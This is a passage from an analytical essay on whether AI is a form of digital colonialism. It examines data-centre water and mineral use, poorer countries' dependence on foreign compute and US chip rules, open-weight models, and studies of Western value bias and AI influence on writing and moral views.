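Unlike local environmental costs, carbon dioxide emissions affect the climate everywhere. Wilson and colleagues cite projections that data centres may soon use as much electricity as the whole of Africa. Many poor countries are badly exposed to a warming climate and use little AI, so this division of costs and benefits does look unfair. But the same is true of emissions from rich countries' cars and flights, and the International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres of all kinds caused only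 about 0.5% of the emissions from burning fuel.

### The water figure in Chile

Much of the argument about water comes down to one proposed Google data centre in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in greater Santiago. Residents had opposed it for years when Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that it could need more than a thousand times as much water as the whole population, according to a WIRED article that Undark (2025) republished. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, thought this could not be right. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good.)

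He was correct. Hao (2025) investigated, thanked him and explained what had happened. A Chilean government document gave the residents' water use in litres when the figures were really in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. The population therefore looked as if it used a thousandth of the water it did. The corrected calculation is as follows:

1. Google's environmental report said that the data centre could use 169 litres a second, which is about 5.33 billion litres a year.
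2. The residents of Cerrillos used about 5.10 billion litres at home in 2019.
3. Dividing the first by the second gives 1.045, so the data centre could use slightly more than all the residents.

Masley's *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* puts the data centre's likely use much lower, at about 0.22 times the city's and 3 per cent of the municipal system that supplies it. The higher figure of 1.045 times the city's use is based on 169 litres a second, the most Google could have drawn. Masley says that data centres seem to use only about 20 per cent of their permitted amount on average, which would reduce the ratio to about 0.21.

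Hao refuses to apply a discount, saying that researchers have not agreed on one and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for example, asked the government of Aragon, in Spain, to raise the water limit for its three data centres there by 48 per cent.

Both have a point. "Could use" is accurate, but many readers will take a legal maximum as a forecast. It would be fairer to say that the data centre might use about a fifth as much water as the town's households, and could legally use as much as all of them. Even a fifth is a lot in a region that has had more than a decade of drought.

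The correction also matters to the colonial argument. Taking a thousand times a town's water would destroy the town, but Google wanted somewhere between a fifth and all of the amount the town's households use. That makes this a serious but ordinary planning dispute, of a kind that Spain also has. Chile's institutions also had some power in the dispute. An environmental court partly overturned the permit in 2024, and Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

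Hao made a second correction, to an estimate that AI could require 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water a year worldwide by 2027. She had written "consume", but the estimate was of water use, or withdrawal. A power station that takes water from a river and returns most of it has withdrawn far more than it has consumed. Willison, in *The AI water issue is fake*, quotes Masley's estimate that all US data centres, which mostly did non-AI work, consumed about 0.2 per cent of the country's freshwater in 2023. Wells near a data centre could still run dry, so it makes sense to judge each site by its own water supply.

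### Cobalt and lithium

Mining is the environmental burden that falls most clearly on former colonies, and the one for which AI's share is hardest to estimate. The Democratic Republic of the Congo produces about three quarters of the world's mined cobalt, some of it from small mines where people dig by hand in dangerous conditions. Most cobalt goes into batteries, mainly for electric cars and phones. There seems to be no good estimate of AI's share of cobalt or lithium demand.

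A rough calculation suggests that data centres account for a small share of demand for lithium batteries. They need lithium mainly for backup batteries. If the world's data centres could draw 150 gigawatts between them, and each had enough lithium batteries to run for ten minutes, they would need 25 gigawatt-hours of batteries in total. Electric vehicles took roughly 950 gigawatt-hours in 2024 alone. Some new AI sites install far larger batteries to smooth their demand for power, so the share may grow, but these batteries usually contain no cobalt.

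AI has a larger effect on demand for other materials. The International Energy Agency has estimated that by 2030 data centres could account for about 2 per cent of world copper demand and could need more than a tenth of today's supply of gallium, a metal used in some chips and power equipment. China refines nearly all gallium. Australia, a rich country, is the largest producer of lithium, although many Aboriginal people would say that mining companies there still profit from land that settlers took.

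Congo's cobalt fits the colonial comparison best. Under Belgian rule, a European company mined copper in the same region with forced labour and sent the profits abroad. The country still exports most of its cobalt for others to refine, much as a colony would have. But Chinese companies now control many of the largest mines, and Congo's government can restrict exports, which Belgium's colonial subjects could not do. In 2025 the government suspended cobalt exports for months and then set quotas, which pushed up the world price.

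The case against AI in particular is much weaker than the case against the mines, because Congolese miners would dig up almost as much cobalt if every AI data centre closed.

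## Whether poorer countries depend on foreign models and computing power

Congo can raise the world price of cobalt by restricting its exports, but it has no similar power over the companies that sell it AI. However, nearly every country imports AI, and importing a product is different from depending on its seller. Kenya, for example, buys Japanese lorries but is not usually described as dependent on Toyota.

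### Three tests for dependence

Three questions help to separate dependence from ordinary trade:

1. Can the supplier cut the buyer off?
2. Can the buyer switch to another supplier?
3. Who sets the terms?

Kenya could easily cope if Toyota stopped selling it lorries. The lorries already there would keep running, and Kenya could buy new ones from Isuzu. That competition also limits what Toyota can charge. A rented AI model stops working as soon as the supplier closes the account, so it matters a great deal whether the buyer can switch to another supplier.

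The cost of switching to a rival limits how much a foreign supplier can raise its price. Suppose a tax office pays $2 million a year for a foreign model, and switching to a rival's would cost $600,000 in testing and staff time. If the supplier raises the price by $100,000 a year, the office would need six years to recover the cost of switching, so it will probably pay. If the supplier raises the price by $1 million a year, the office would recover that cost in about seven months, so it will probably leave.

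Having several suppliers is no protection, however, if one government can give orders to all of them.

### Where the chips are and who owns them

The best-known map of AI compute comes from the University of Oxford. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) examine how much compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They studied nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70 per cent of the world market. They went through the providers' public websites and customer pages and noted which AI chips each "cloud region" (a cluster of large, connected data centres) offers. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* also describes this method.

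ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of 225 cloud regions had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to running models, not training them. The United States had 26 of the 132, China 22 and the European Union 27. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa.

The count gives the same weight to a cloud region with a few hundred chips as to one with a hundred thousand, and it leaves out small local providers and the private data centres of companies such as Meta. The geographic distribution of cloud regions also changes slowly. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) found that six large providers increased their cloud regions by 7 per cent in 2025, including two new regions in Mexico and two in Indonesia.

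A country without AI data centres is not necessarily dependent. A developer in Nairobi can rent chips in Johannesburg or Frankfurt within minutes, though responses will be slightly slower and the bill will be in foreign currency. Ownership matters more than location, because a company has to obey its home government even when its data centres are abroad. A 2018 American law, for example, lets courts order American companies to hand over data they store in other countries.

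Ownership of computing power is also more concentrated than its location. Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries meet the Oxford team's strictest standard for data centres, which requires a country to have them on its own soil and under its own companies. This result is partly due to the sample, which included only American, Chinese and European providers and so could not have shown that India or Japan qualified. The team acknowledges that local providers outside the census may matter in their home markets. But adding them would not change the findings on chips. Most of the chips in the census came from Nvidia, an American company that has nearly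 all of them made in Taiwan.

Most rich countries also depend on foreign computing power. ITPro cites a survey in which 60 per cent of British industry leaders were concerned about relying on American cloud companies. Britain was the largest colonial power in history, so it is hard to explain this dependence as a legacy of having been colonised. Lehdonvirta compares computing power to oil, whose producers have had outsized influence on world affairs. Many of those producers were former colonies or protectorates, and the countries where drivers queued for petrol in 1973 were rich.

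### Who uses AI

A country depends on foreign AI models only if it uses them. A hospital that has never used a model, for example, loses nothing when the supplier withdraws it. The poorest countries still make very little use of AI.

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* found that middle-income countries accounted for over 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in April 2025, with Brazil, India, Indonesia and Vietnam among the leading users. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent, although they have roughly 8 per cent of the world's people. The average person there therefore used ChatGPT at most an eighth as much as the average person worldwide.

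Two AI companies have published similar figures. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 compared each country's share of the use of Anthropic's model, Claude, with the country's share of working-age people. The ratio was about 7 for Israel and 4.6 for Singapore, but 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Microsoft estimated that about 25 per cent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14 per cent in the Global South. Each company's data mainly cover its own customers, and use has grown a lot since, but the three sources all show higher use in richer countries.

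Countries like Israel and Singapore are therefore the most exposed to a cut-off. For Congo or Malawi, dependence on foreign AI is mostly a forecast, and the present problem is the exclusion Rachel Adams describes. Cheaper models may not solve it. *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 study by Kapur and Rosenberg for the think tank New America, draws on interviews, surveys and case studies and identifies scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions as obstacles to adoption.

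Where AI is available, it can bring large gains even if it is entirely foreign. Policy Magazine's *AI and the Global Majority* describes teachers in Sierra Leone who ask an AI system questions through WhatsApp. An ordinary web search uses about 2.5 megabytes of data, most of it for advertising and page design, while the AI's answer uses less than a kilobyte. Meta owns WhatsApp and could withdraw it at any time. A teacher who lost the service would go back to expensive searches, but she would be no worse off than before she had it, as long as her school had kept its textbooks.

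### When a company suspends a customer

The clearest recent case of a company cutting off a customer in a former colony involved office software. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner 49 per cent owned by the Russian state company Rosneft. Microsoft then suspended Nayara's email and other services. Nayara complained that it had paid for them in full, that it could not access its own data, and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

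So an American company, applying European rules, had disabled part of a business that supplies a good deal of India's fuel. Nayara passed the switching test reasonably well, since it reportedly moved its email to an Indian provider within days. It would have had far more trouble if it had used a rented model to schedule deliveries and monitor its refinery, because replacing the model and testing the new one would have taken months.

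Institutions in rich countries also worry about depending on foreign technology. In 2025 the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague reportedly lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him, though Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court. The court later decided to move to European open-source software.

A cut-off can also fail. OpenAI began blocking developers in China from its models in July 2024, but this gave it no power over them because they could switch to Chinese models. Chinese AI companies immediately offered them discounts and free credits to do so. Two years later, China had the best open-weight models in the world.

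### The American chip rule

There is much less choice of chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Chinese companies responded by renting them in data centres elsewhere, especially in South-east Asia. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

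The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that one of the rule's two main parts applies worldwide. Under it, anyone supplying advanced AI chips needs an American licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure the American government uses for chips. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2022, scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the limit. The largest AI data centres have more than a hundred times as many.

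The licence requirement still applies after the sale. If a data centre bought its chips for local banks and later wants to rent them to a Chinese company above the limit, it needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get one or may face restrictions on future supplies.

The other part covers Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where advanced chips now need a licence unless the buyer has its headquarters or a parent company in the United States. Google can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian company has to apply to the US government for one.

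That exemption looks more colonial than anything else in the rule, because it favours foreign owners over local ones in the local owners' country. The American government has a reason for it, since it can punish an American parent company more easily than a Malaysian one if chips go missing. The choice of countries also seems to be based on the risk of smuggling rather than on poverty or colonial history, since the list includes Singapore, which is richer per person than Britain, and leaves out most of Africa. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the lack of any explanation for Brazil's inclusion and suggests that the reason may be a large data centre planned for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, at the port of Pecém.

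### What Malaysia could refuse

Malaysia has the most at stake. Mustaffa (2026) reports in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent (123.5 billion ringgit) of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. One industry source told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in South-east Asia "may not happen" because of the rule. The source was anonymous and had left the project he managed, so the figure is only one person's guess.

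On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Malaysian government promptly told data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven. It had already said that its data centres must comply with American rules on AI chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysian officials thus applied an American blacklist to data centres in Malaysia.

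Malaysia has also found it hard to turn to China. In May 2025, days after American officials warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips, a deputy minister announced that Malaysia would be the first country outside China to run Huawei's AI servers on a national scale. Her office withdrew the announcement the next day without explanation.

But the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, has refused some of what the United States wants. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he accepts a condition that chips made in Malaysia by American companies may be exported only to the United States. This condition appears to come from trade negotiations, not the November rule. He rejects any condition that would stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. He told parliament that Malaysia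 had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries.

Malaysia depends on American chips by all three tests, because the United States can cut it off from the best ones, it can't readily replace them, and Washington sets most of the terms. It is less clear whether this is also neocolonialism. An outside power is directing which companies may use data centres in Malaysia, which resembles what Nkrumah described. But the United States is targeting China, and it has put similar pressure on the Netherlands, a former colonial power in what is now Malaysia. The Dutch government stopped ASML from selling its most advanced chip-making machines to China. It seems more accurate to call this the leverage of a great power, which affects countries with little to bargain with the most.

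Malaysia has some bargaining power because American companies want its land and electricity. They were its largest foreign investors in the same nine months, with about 60 billion ringgit, compared with about 38 billion from China.

Malaysia's October 2025 trade agreement with the United States is a less visible form of control. As the political analyst Kambale Musavuli points out in an essay for Peoples Dispatch, it requires Malaysia to ensure that data can cross its borders to trusted destinations and forbids digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) counts the power to regulate what crosses a border as one of several kinds of sovereignty, and Malaysia gave up part of that power in return for better access to the American market. American pressure also led Canada, a rich ally, to drop its digital services tax in June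 2025.

Musavuli also cites accidents. A break in undersea cables cut off millions of people in West Africa in March 2024, and a failure at Amazon's cloud business in October 2025 interrupted payments and other services on several continents. These accidents show how fragile access to digital services is, but nobody used them to control anyone, and the Amazon failure also disrupted British banks.

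### How far behind open-weight models are

The best evidence against lasting dependence is that anyone can download models nearly as good as the ones companies rent out. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap in days by taking an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

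Other measurements give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap at six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. That difference suggests some open-weight models do better on familiar tests than they would on unfamiliar work. Raschka also notes that the leading laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

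Even a ten-month delay matters little to most public services, because a model that was good enough for a tax office ten months ago is usually good enough now. The delay matters much more in cybersecurity, where an attacker may have the newer model.

Running these models takes less hardware than people often assume. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1,100 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80, so a single copy needs at least 14 chips. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost $420,000, before electricity, staff and the extra memory that conversations use. A finance ministry in a poor country could afford that. Serving millions of citizens at once would take hundreds or thousands of chips. Small models are often the better choice. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes one that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on East African farmers' phones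 without a signal.

The answers to the three tests depend on what exactly a country is buying.

| What the country uses | Can the supplier cut it off? | Can it switch? | Who sets the terms? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A closed model, rented over the internet | Yes, at once | Usually, within weeks or months | The developer, under its own country's law |
| An open-weight model on rented foreign servers | The cloud company can, but the country keeps the model | Yes, if other servers are free | The cloud company and its government |
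| An open-weight model on the country's own chips | No, though the developer can stop releasing new versions | Yes | Mostly the country, within the model's licence |
| New advanced chips | Yes, but chips already installed keep working | Barely | Nvidia and the American government |

A country using open-weight models would therefore keep the ones it had if its supplier turned hostile, but it would gradually fall behind without new versions. It could adapt the old models but not easily build successors, because none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with a full account of the training data.

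CSIS's *An Open Door* reports that developing countries see a risk of "digital colonialism" if they can't adapt existing models or build their own. Open-weight models have largely removed the worry about adapting existing models, at least where people have the skills to do it.

### What national programmes have bought

Some governments also want their own models and data centres. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, counted 21 national projects to train models from scratch as of June 2026. Most countries that pursue a model adjust an open-weight one using local data, which costs a fraction as much as training from scratch.

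India has done more than the other countries considered here to develop its own models and computing capacity. Its IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024, has a budget of about $1.2 billion over five years. By late 2025 it had arranged access to about 38,000 chips, which Indian companies and researchers could rent for less than a dollar an hour each. The Bangalore company Sarvam used chips from the programme to train models from scratch, and presented one with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. This is a real achievement on that budget, but India is still behind the leaders, which spend far more. Amazon's capital spending in 2025 exceeded the mission's five-year budget about every three and a half days.

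In 2024, Brazil announced a plan worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion at the time) through 2028. It included a supercomputer meant to be among the five most powerful in the world. Because the Brazilian government isn't an American company, it would need Washington's permission under the November rule to buy the most advanced American chips for the supercomputer.

A Chilean research centre, CENIA, led a cheaper effort with dozens of institutions across Latin America. Their model, Latam-GPT, came out in February 2026 after reported spending of about $550,000. The team built it on Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and developed the first version on Amazon's servers. Using two American companies to reduce dependence on American companies is fairly sensible by the three tests, because Meta can't take back the weights and the team could move its model to other servers if Amazon closed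 the account. But half a million dollars isn't enough to build a rival to the best models, and a government that chose Latam-GPT for everything out of patriotism would give its citizens a worse service.

The largest plan in Africa has come from Cassava Technologies, a private company founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa. In 2025 it said it would install 12,000 Nvidia chips in South Africa, Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, at a cost of up to $720 million. With African ownership, no American cloud company could close an African customer's account, but Cassava would still need new chips every few years.

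CNAS concludes that national data centres only move a country's exposure from one layer of American technology to another. It doesn't foresee any such project outside China becoming wholly independent of American technology in the near term. That is right about chips, but it matters which layer a country depends on. If Nvidia refused to sell to Cassava, Cassava's existing chips would keep working for years, whereas Nayara lost its email overnight. A government that owns its equipment instead of renting a service therefore has more time to respond if a supplier cuts it off.

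The case is weaker when the foreign supplier also runs the equipment. Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI all sell products that promise "sovereignty", which Tech Policy Press' *Sovereignty Myth-Making in the AI Race* calls "sovereignty as a service". Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that these products do give countries more control over infrastructure, data and local use of models, but often rearrange their dependence. Before signing, a buyer could ask what would still work if the company's home government ordered it to stop providing service. A local data centre might not work for long if it needs software updates and passwords from a company in Seattle.

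The World Bank thinks most developing countries may not need their own foundation models and can benefit from adapting existing ones. That seems like good advice for a government with $50 million to spend. The money would train a model that was out of date within months, or it could pay for chips, engineers and several useful services built on existing models.

### Whether Chinese models end dependence or change its source

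The best open-weight models are Chinese, so a country that adopts them might only come to rely on China instead of the United States. Much depends on whether it runs the models itself. If Ethiopians use a Chinese chatbot through its app, the company can see what they type and can close the service, so they are no more independent than they were with an American supplier. But neither the developer nor the Chinese government can switch off the same model if Addis Ababa University downloads it and runs it on its own machines.

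Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot with open weights, was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. Microsoft competes with DeepSeek, so it had little reason to exaggerate the chatbot's popularity.

The university would still rely on China for the next version, and Chinese companies could stop publishing their weights once they had enough customers, or because their government told them to. Raschka's figures suggest that without Chinese releases, the best available open-weight model would be Ergo, which is about three months further behind. That is a surprisingly small loss, but the estimate assumes that American companies would keep publishing models without Chinese competition, which may be a large part of why they publish them.

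Governments and firms in poorer countries benefit from the rivalry between American and Chinese suppliers. They can run a Chinese model on American chips, or threaten to switch to a Chinese company when an American contract comes up for renewal. Mozilla found that the best open model cost 60 per cent as much as the leading closed model and scored only three points lower. A local firm that builds a crop-advice service on the open model keeps the savings, and also keeps its customers' data if it runs the model itself. Such a firm has a good deal of freedom because it can change suppliers quickly, even if it could look like a middleman for foreign technology under the comprador argument.

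China offers poorer countries less of an alternative to American suppliers in chips than in other parts of AI. Huawei makes AI chips, but it has struggled to produce enough even for Chinese customers, and choosing them can anger the United States, as Malaysia found.

### Digital non-alignment

Musavuli calls for a "Digital Bandung", in which poorer countries would agree on common standards, negotiate with technology companies as a group and build regional data centres. The name refers to the 1955 conference in Indonesia where Asian and African governments, many of them newly independent, met to oppose colonialism. He names Congo's minerals as one of Africa's strengths, and Congo's cobalt quotas offer some support for this. He also recommends working with the BRICS countries, which is hard to reconcile with non-alignment because the group includes China and Russia.

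Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* accepts that only the United States and China can currently afford to control every layer of AI. More modestly, it proposes that other countries pool enough compute to make their dependence reversible. If a country lost its supplier, the reserve would have to keep tax offices, hospitals and payment systems running on open-weight models until the country found another, but it would not have to compete with OpenAI. Even a small reserve would strengthen a regulator's bargaining position, because a company's threat to leave is less serious when the country has a substitute.

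Like insurance, a shared reserve of chips can fall short when too many members need it at once. Suppose ten countries each need 2,000 chips in an emergency and share a reserve of 4,000. If a company suspends one or two of them, the reserve is enough. If the United States restricts all ten at once, as it did with five countries in November, each gets 400 chips, a fifth of what it needs. The members would also depend on whichever country hosted the reserve, and would need an agreement to stop it from keeping the chips for itself in a crisis.

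## Whether AI systems spread Western values and languages

A country that runs an open-weight model on its own chips no longer needs a supplier's permission to use it, but the model keeps the values and languages its developer trained into it. Mollema's epistemic reason for decolonising AI is that these systems present skewed knowledge as neutral fact. That reason would still apply if nobody depended on foreign suppliers. The charge that AI imposes Western culture combines three claims: models lean towards Western values, using them changes what people write or think, and they serve speakers of smaller languages badly. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a model could lean towards Western values without changing what its users write or think.

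### Whose values models express

Most tests give a model a questionnaire written for people. Many take their questions from the World Values Survey, which has covered religion, politics and morality in a wide range of countries since the 1980s. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a map of cultures that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel drew from the survey. The map places each country on two axes using ten indicators, such as the importance of God and whether abortion can be justified. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other runs from survival, roughly a concern with security, to self-expression, which includes tolerance and political participation.

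In 2024 Yan Tao and colleagues placed five of OpenAI's models on this map, and all five were near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with twelve models, including four from China and one from France. Two refused too many questions to be placed, and the other ten were all in the self-expression half of the map. GPT-4o's coordinates were 3.66 and 0.18, close to the 2024 average of 3.35 and 0.50.

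The exact positions mean much less. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about as far as some countries are from each other. For 49 of 117 pairs of model and question, answers varied more with rewording and chance than they did between models. This undermines claims that one model is more Swedish than another, but not the finding that the models lean Western as a group, because the same result would appear if every model gave nearly the same Western answer.

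Chinese models provide a better test of where the lean comes from. For *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), Haslett, Huang and colleagues gave two surveys to ten American and ten Chinese models and compared the answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. One survey asked whether 19 actions, such as divorce and euthanasia, can be justified. The other covered moral concerns such as loyalty and care. The researchers compared the answers using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of answers follow exactly the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated.

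All twenty models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the survey about justifying actions, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese respondents by about 0.30, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models. The models and the Americans were more willing than Chinese respondents to justify homosexuality and casual sex, and less willing to justify corporal punishment.

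No American company decides what the Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot release, and the Chinese government requires the country's models to reflect socialist values. If these models still answer like Americans, American values can spread through AI without anyone in America imposing them. Haslett and colleagues suspect that the models answer this way because of the amount of English on the web and the standard methods for training models to be harmless. Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones.

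Other tests of Chinese models gave partly different results. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Alibaba's Qwen closely matched Chinese values when working in Chinese, while DeepSeek was often closer to the American models. All these studies used models that are no longer among the best.

A more serious doubt is whether a model's questionnaire answers predict anything its users will see. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) reviewed fourteen tests of models' values and found that only three reported any reliability statistics. They also cite a comparison between models' answers to a values questionnaire and the same models' responses to everyday situations, which found a median correlation of 0.04, close to zero.

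Evidence from ordinary tasks is therefore more useful, though there is less of it. Rettberg and Wigers had GPT-4o mini write 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. According to *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026), nearly all had the same plot, in which somebody reconnects with a small community by peacefully settling a minor conflict. This is good evidence that the model writes similar stories for different nationalities, but the plot isn't obviously Western.

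*Same question, different history* (2026) examines inventions that several countries claim, and finds that asking an AI system in English tends to produce the most Anglocentric account. Rival claims appear mainly when the question is in the claimant's language. A student in Lagos who asks in English who invented the radio will probably read about Guglielmo Marconi, who patented it in Britain. She would be more likely to read about Alexander Popov if she asked in Russian. She studies in English because Britain ruled Nigeria, so she gets the English-speaking world's version of a dispute that didn't involve her country.

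### An experiment with Indian and American writers

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) is the best-known test of whether AI changes people's writing. The researchers recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online. Each participant wrote four short pieces in English: one about a favourite food, one about a public figure, one about a festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. While typing, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, received autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The others wrote without help.

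The AI's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals. Indians who wrote about Diwali with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings, while those who wrote without it more often described worship and other rituals.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the effect by converting each essay into a list of numbers representing its meaning and comparing the lists. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, an effect of 0.44 standard deviations. A program they trained to identify a writer's country was 90.6 per cent accurate when the writers had not used AI and 83.5 per cent accurate when they had. On the emails alone, its accuracy fell from 82.9 per cent to 60 per cent, which is not much better than guessing.

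Some of this convergence would have happened whatever the model's culture, because the same model supplied about half of the Indians' text and 42 per cent of the Americans'. Comparing one group's AI-assisted essays with the other group's unaided ones is more informative. By that measure, AI moved the Indians' essays towards the Americans' by 0.22 standard deviations and the Americans' towards the Indians' by 0.12. The Indians' essays moved more, as critics expect, but both effects are small, and the Indians had accepted more of the model's suggestions.

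The result is also less certain than the reported statistics suggest, because the main test treated 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when they came from only 118 people. The writers' choice of subject did not change much either. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI chose Christmas, as did 5 of the 36 who wrote with it. The share who chose an Indian public figure fell from 54 to 44 per cent with AI, but in groups this small that could easily be chance.

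*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) shows that this kind of similarity score can register a change in text length as a change in content. That problem doesn't seem to affect this experiment, because its essays were all of similar length and the risk is greatest in studies that follow texts over time.

Agarwal and colleagues found decent evidence that an AI model can make Indians' writing more American. They call it "concrete evidence of AI colonialism", but whether it is colonialism depends partly on whether the influence runs only one way, and a later experiment suggests that it doesn't.

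In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) studied 86 Japanese and 89 American employees. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor in their own language: one alone, one with a direct AI draft and one with an indirect, apologetic AI draft. The direct draft reduced the number of polite or indirect expressions per 100 words by 3.7 among the Japanese writers, and the indirect draft raised it by 4.9 among the Americans. Drafts that suited the writer's own culture changed it by about 0.5 or less.

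Americans drifted towards Japanese manners at least as readily as Japanese people drifted towards American ones. People kept most of what the software gave them, and the draft's words made up 87 to 95 per cent of the average email. The effect in daily life therefore depends on which drafts real assistants offer, and Sakai and colleagues deliberately chose drafts that contrasted strongly. They also noticed that all three models they used to prepare the drafts wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese.

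A Japanese employee's language thus gives the assistant a hint about her manners, which it doesn't get from an Indian who writes to her boss in English. The Indian writes in English largely because of British rule, so if this is right, the pull towards American style should be strongest in former British colonies. An experiment could check this by comparing Indians who write in English with Indians who write in Hindi.

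### Whether AI changes what people believe

We can learn little about what people think from emails that a model mostly wrote, but two experiments measured people's values directly. In the first, *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 American adults advised people who faced real dilemmas. Some discussed the problem for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed not to recommend anything, while a control group read fixed AI-generated text. Those who had chatted then gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to their obligations to others. The shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, but it had mostly disappeared by the next task.

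Critics would expect a Western model to push people toward more individualism. But every participant was American, so the experiment can't show that Western values spread to anyone else.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) found that a chatbot could shift people's moral judgments for at least two weeks. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated how immoral they found acts such as a manager promoting his relative. They then discussed some of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Where it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.1 on a nine-point scale, and two weeks later it was 7.0. Ratings of other cases, which participants discussed in neutral chats, did not change.

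The chatbot argued for leniency when someone's first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Extreme ratings tend to drift back towards the middle anyway, so that drift could explain the change in ratings, but Teng and colleagues report that further analysis ruled this out. They tested deliberate persuasion, which is different from a model changing people's values merely because its answers reflect particular values. A government or company could use a chatbot to persuade people deliberately, which is a good reason to worry about who writes its instructions.

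No study seems to have followed people outside the West for months or years to see whether ordinary use of AI changes their values. Agarwal and colleagues warn of "cognitive imperialism", in which people who write like Americans come to think like them, but this remains a conjecture.

### How much worse models are in smaller languages

OpenAI has published results for a long multiple-choice exam professionally translated into fourteen languages. The table shows approximate wrong answers per 100 questions for two of the company's models, GPT-4o (2024) and the reasoning version of GPT-5 (2025).

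| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 16 | 9 |
| Bengali | 20 | 11 |
| Swahili | 22 | 12 |
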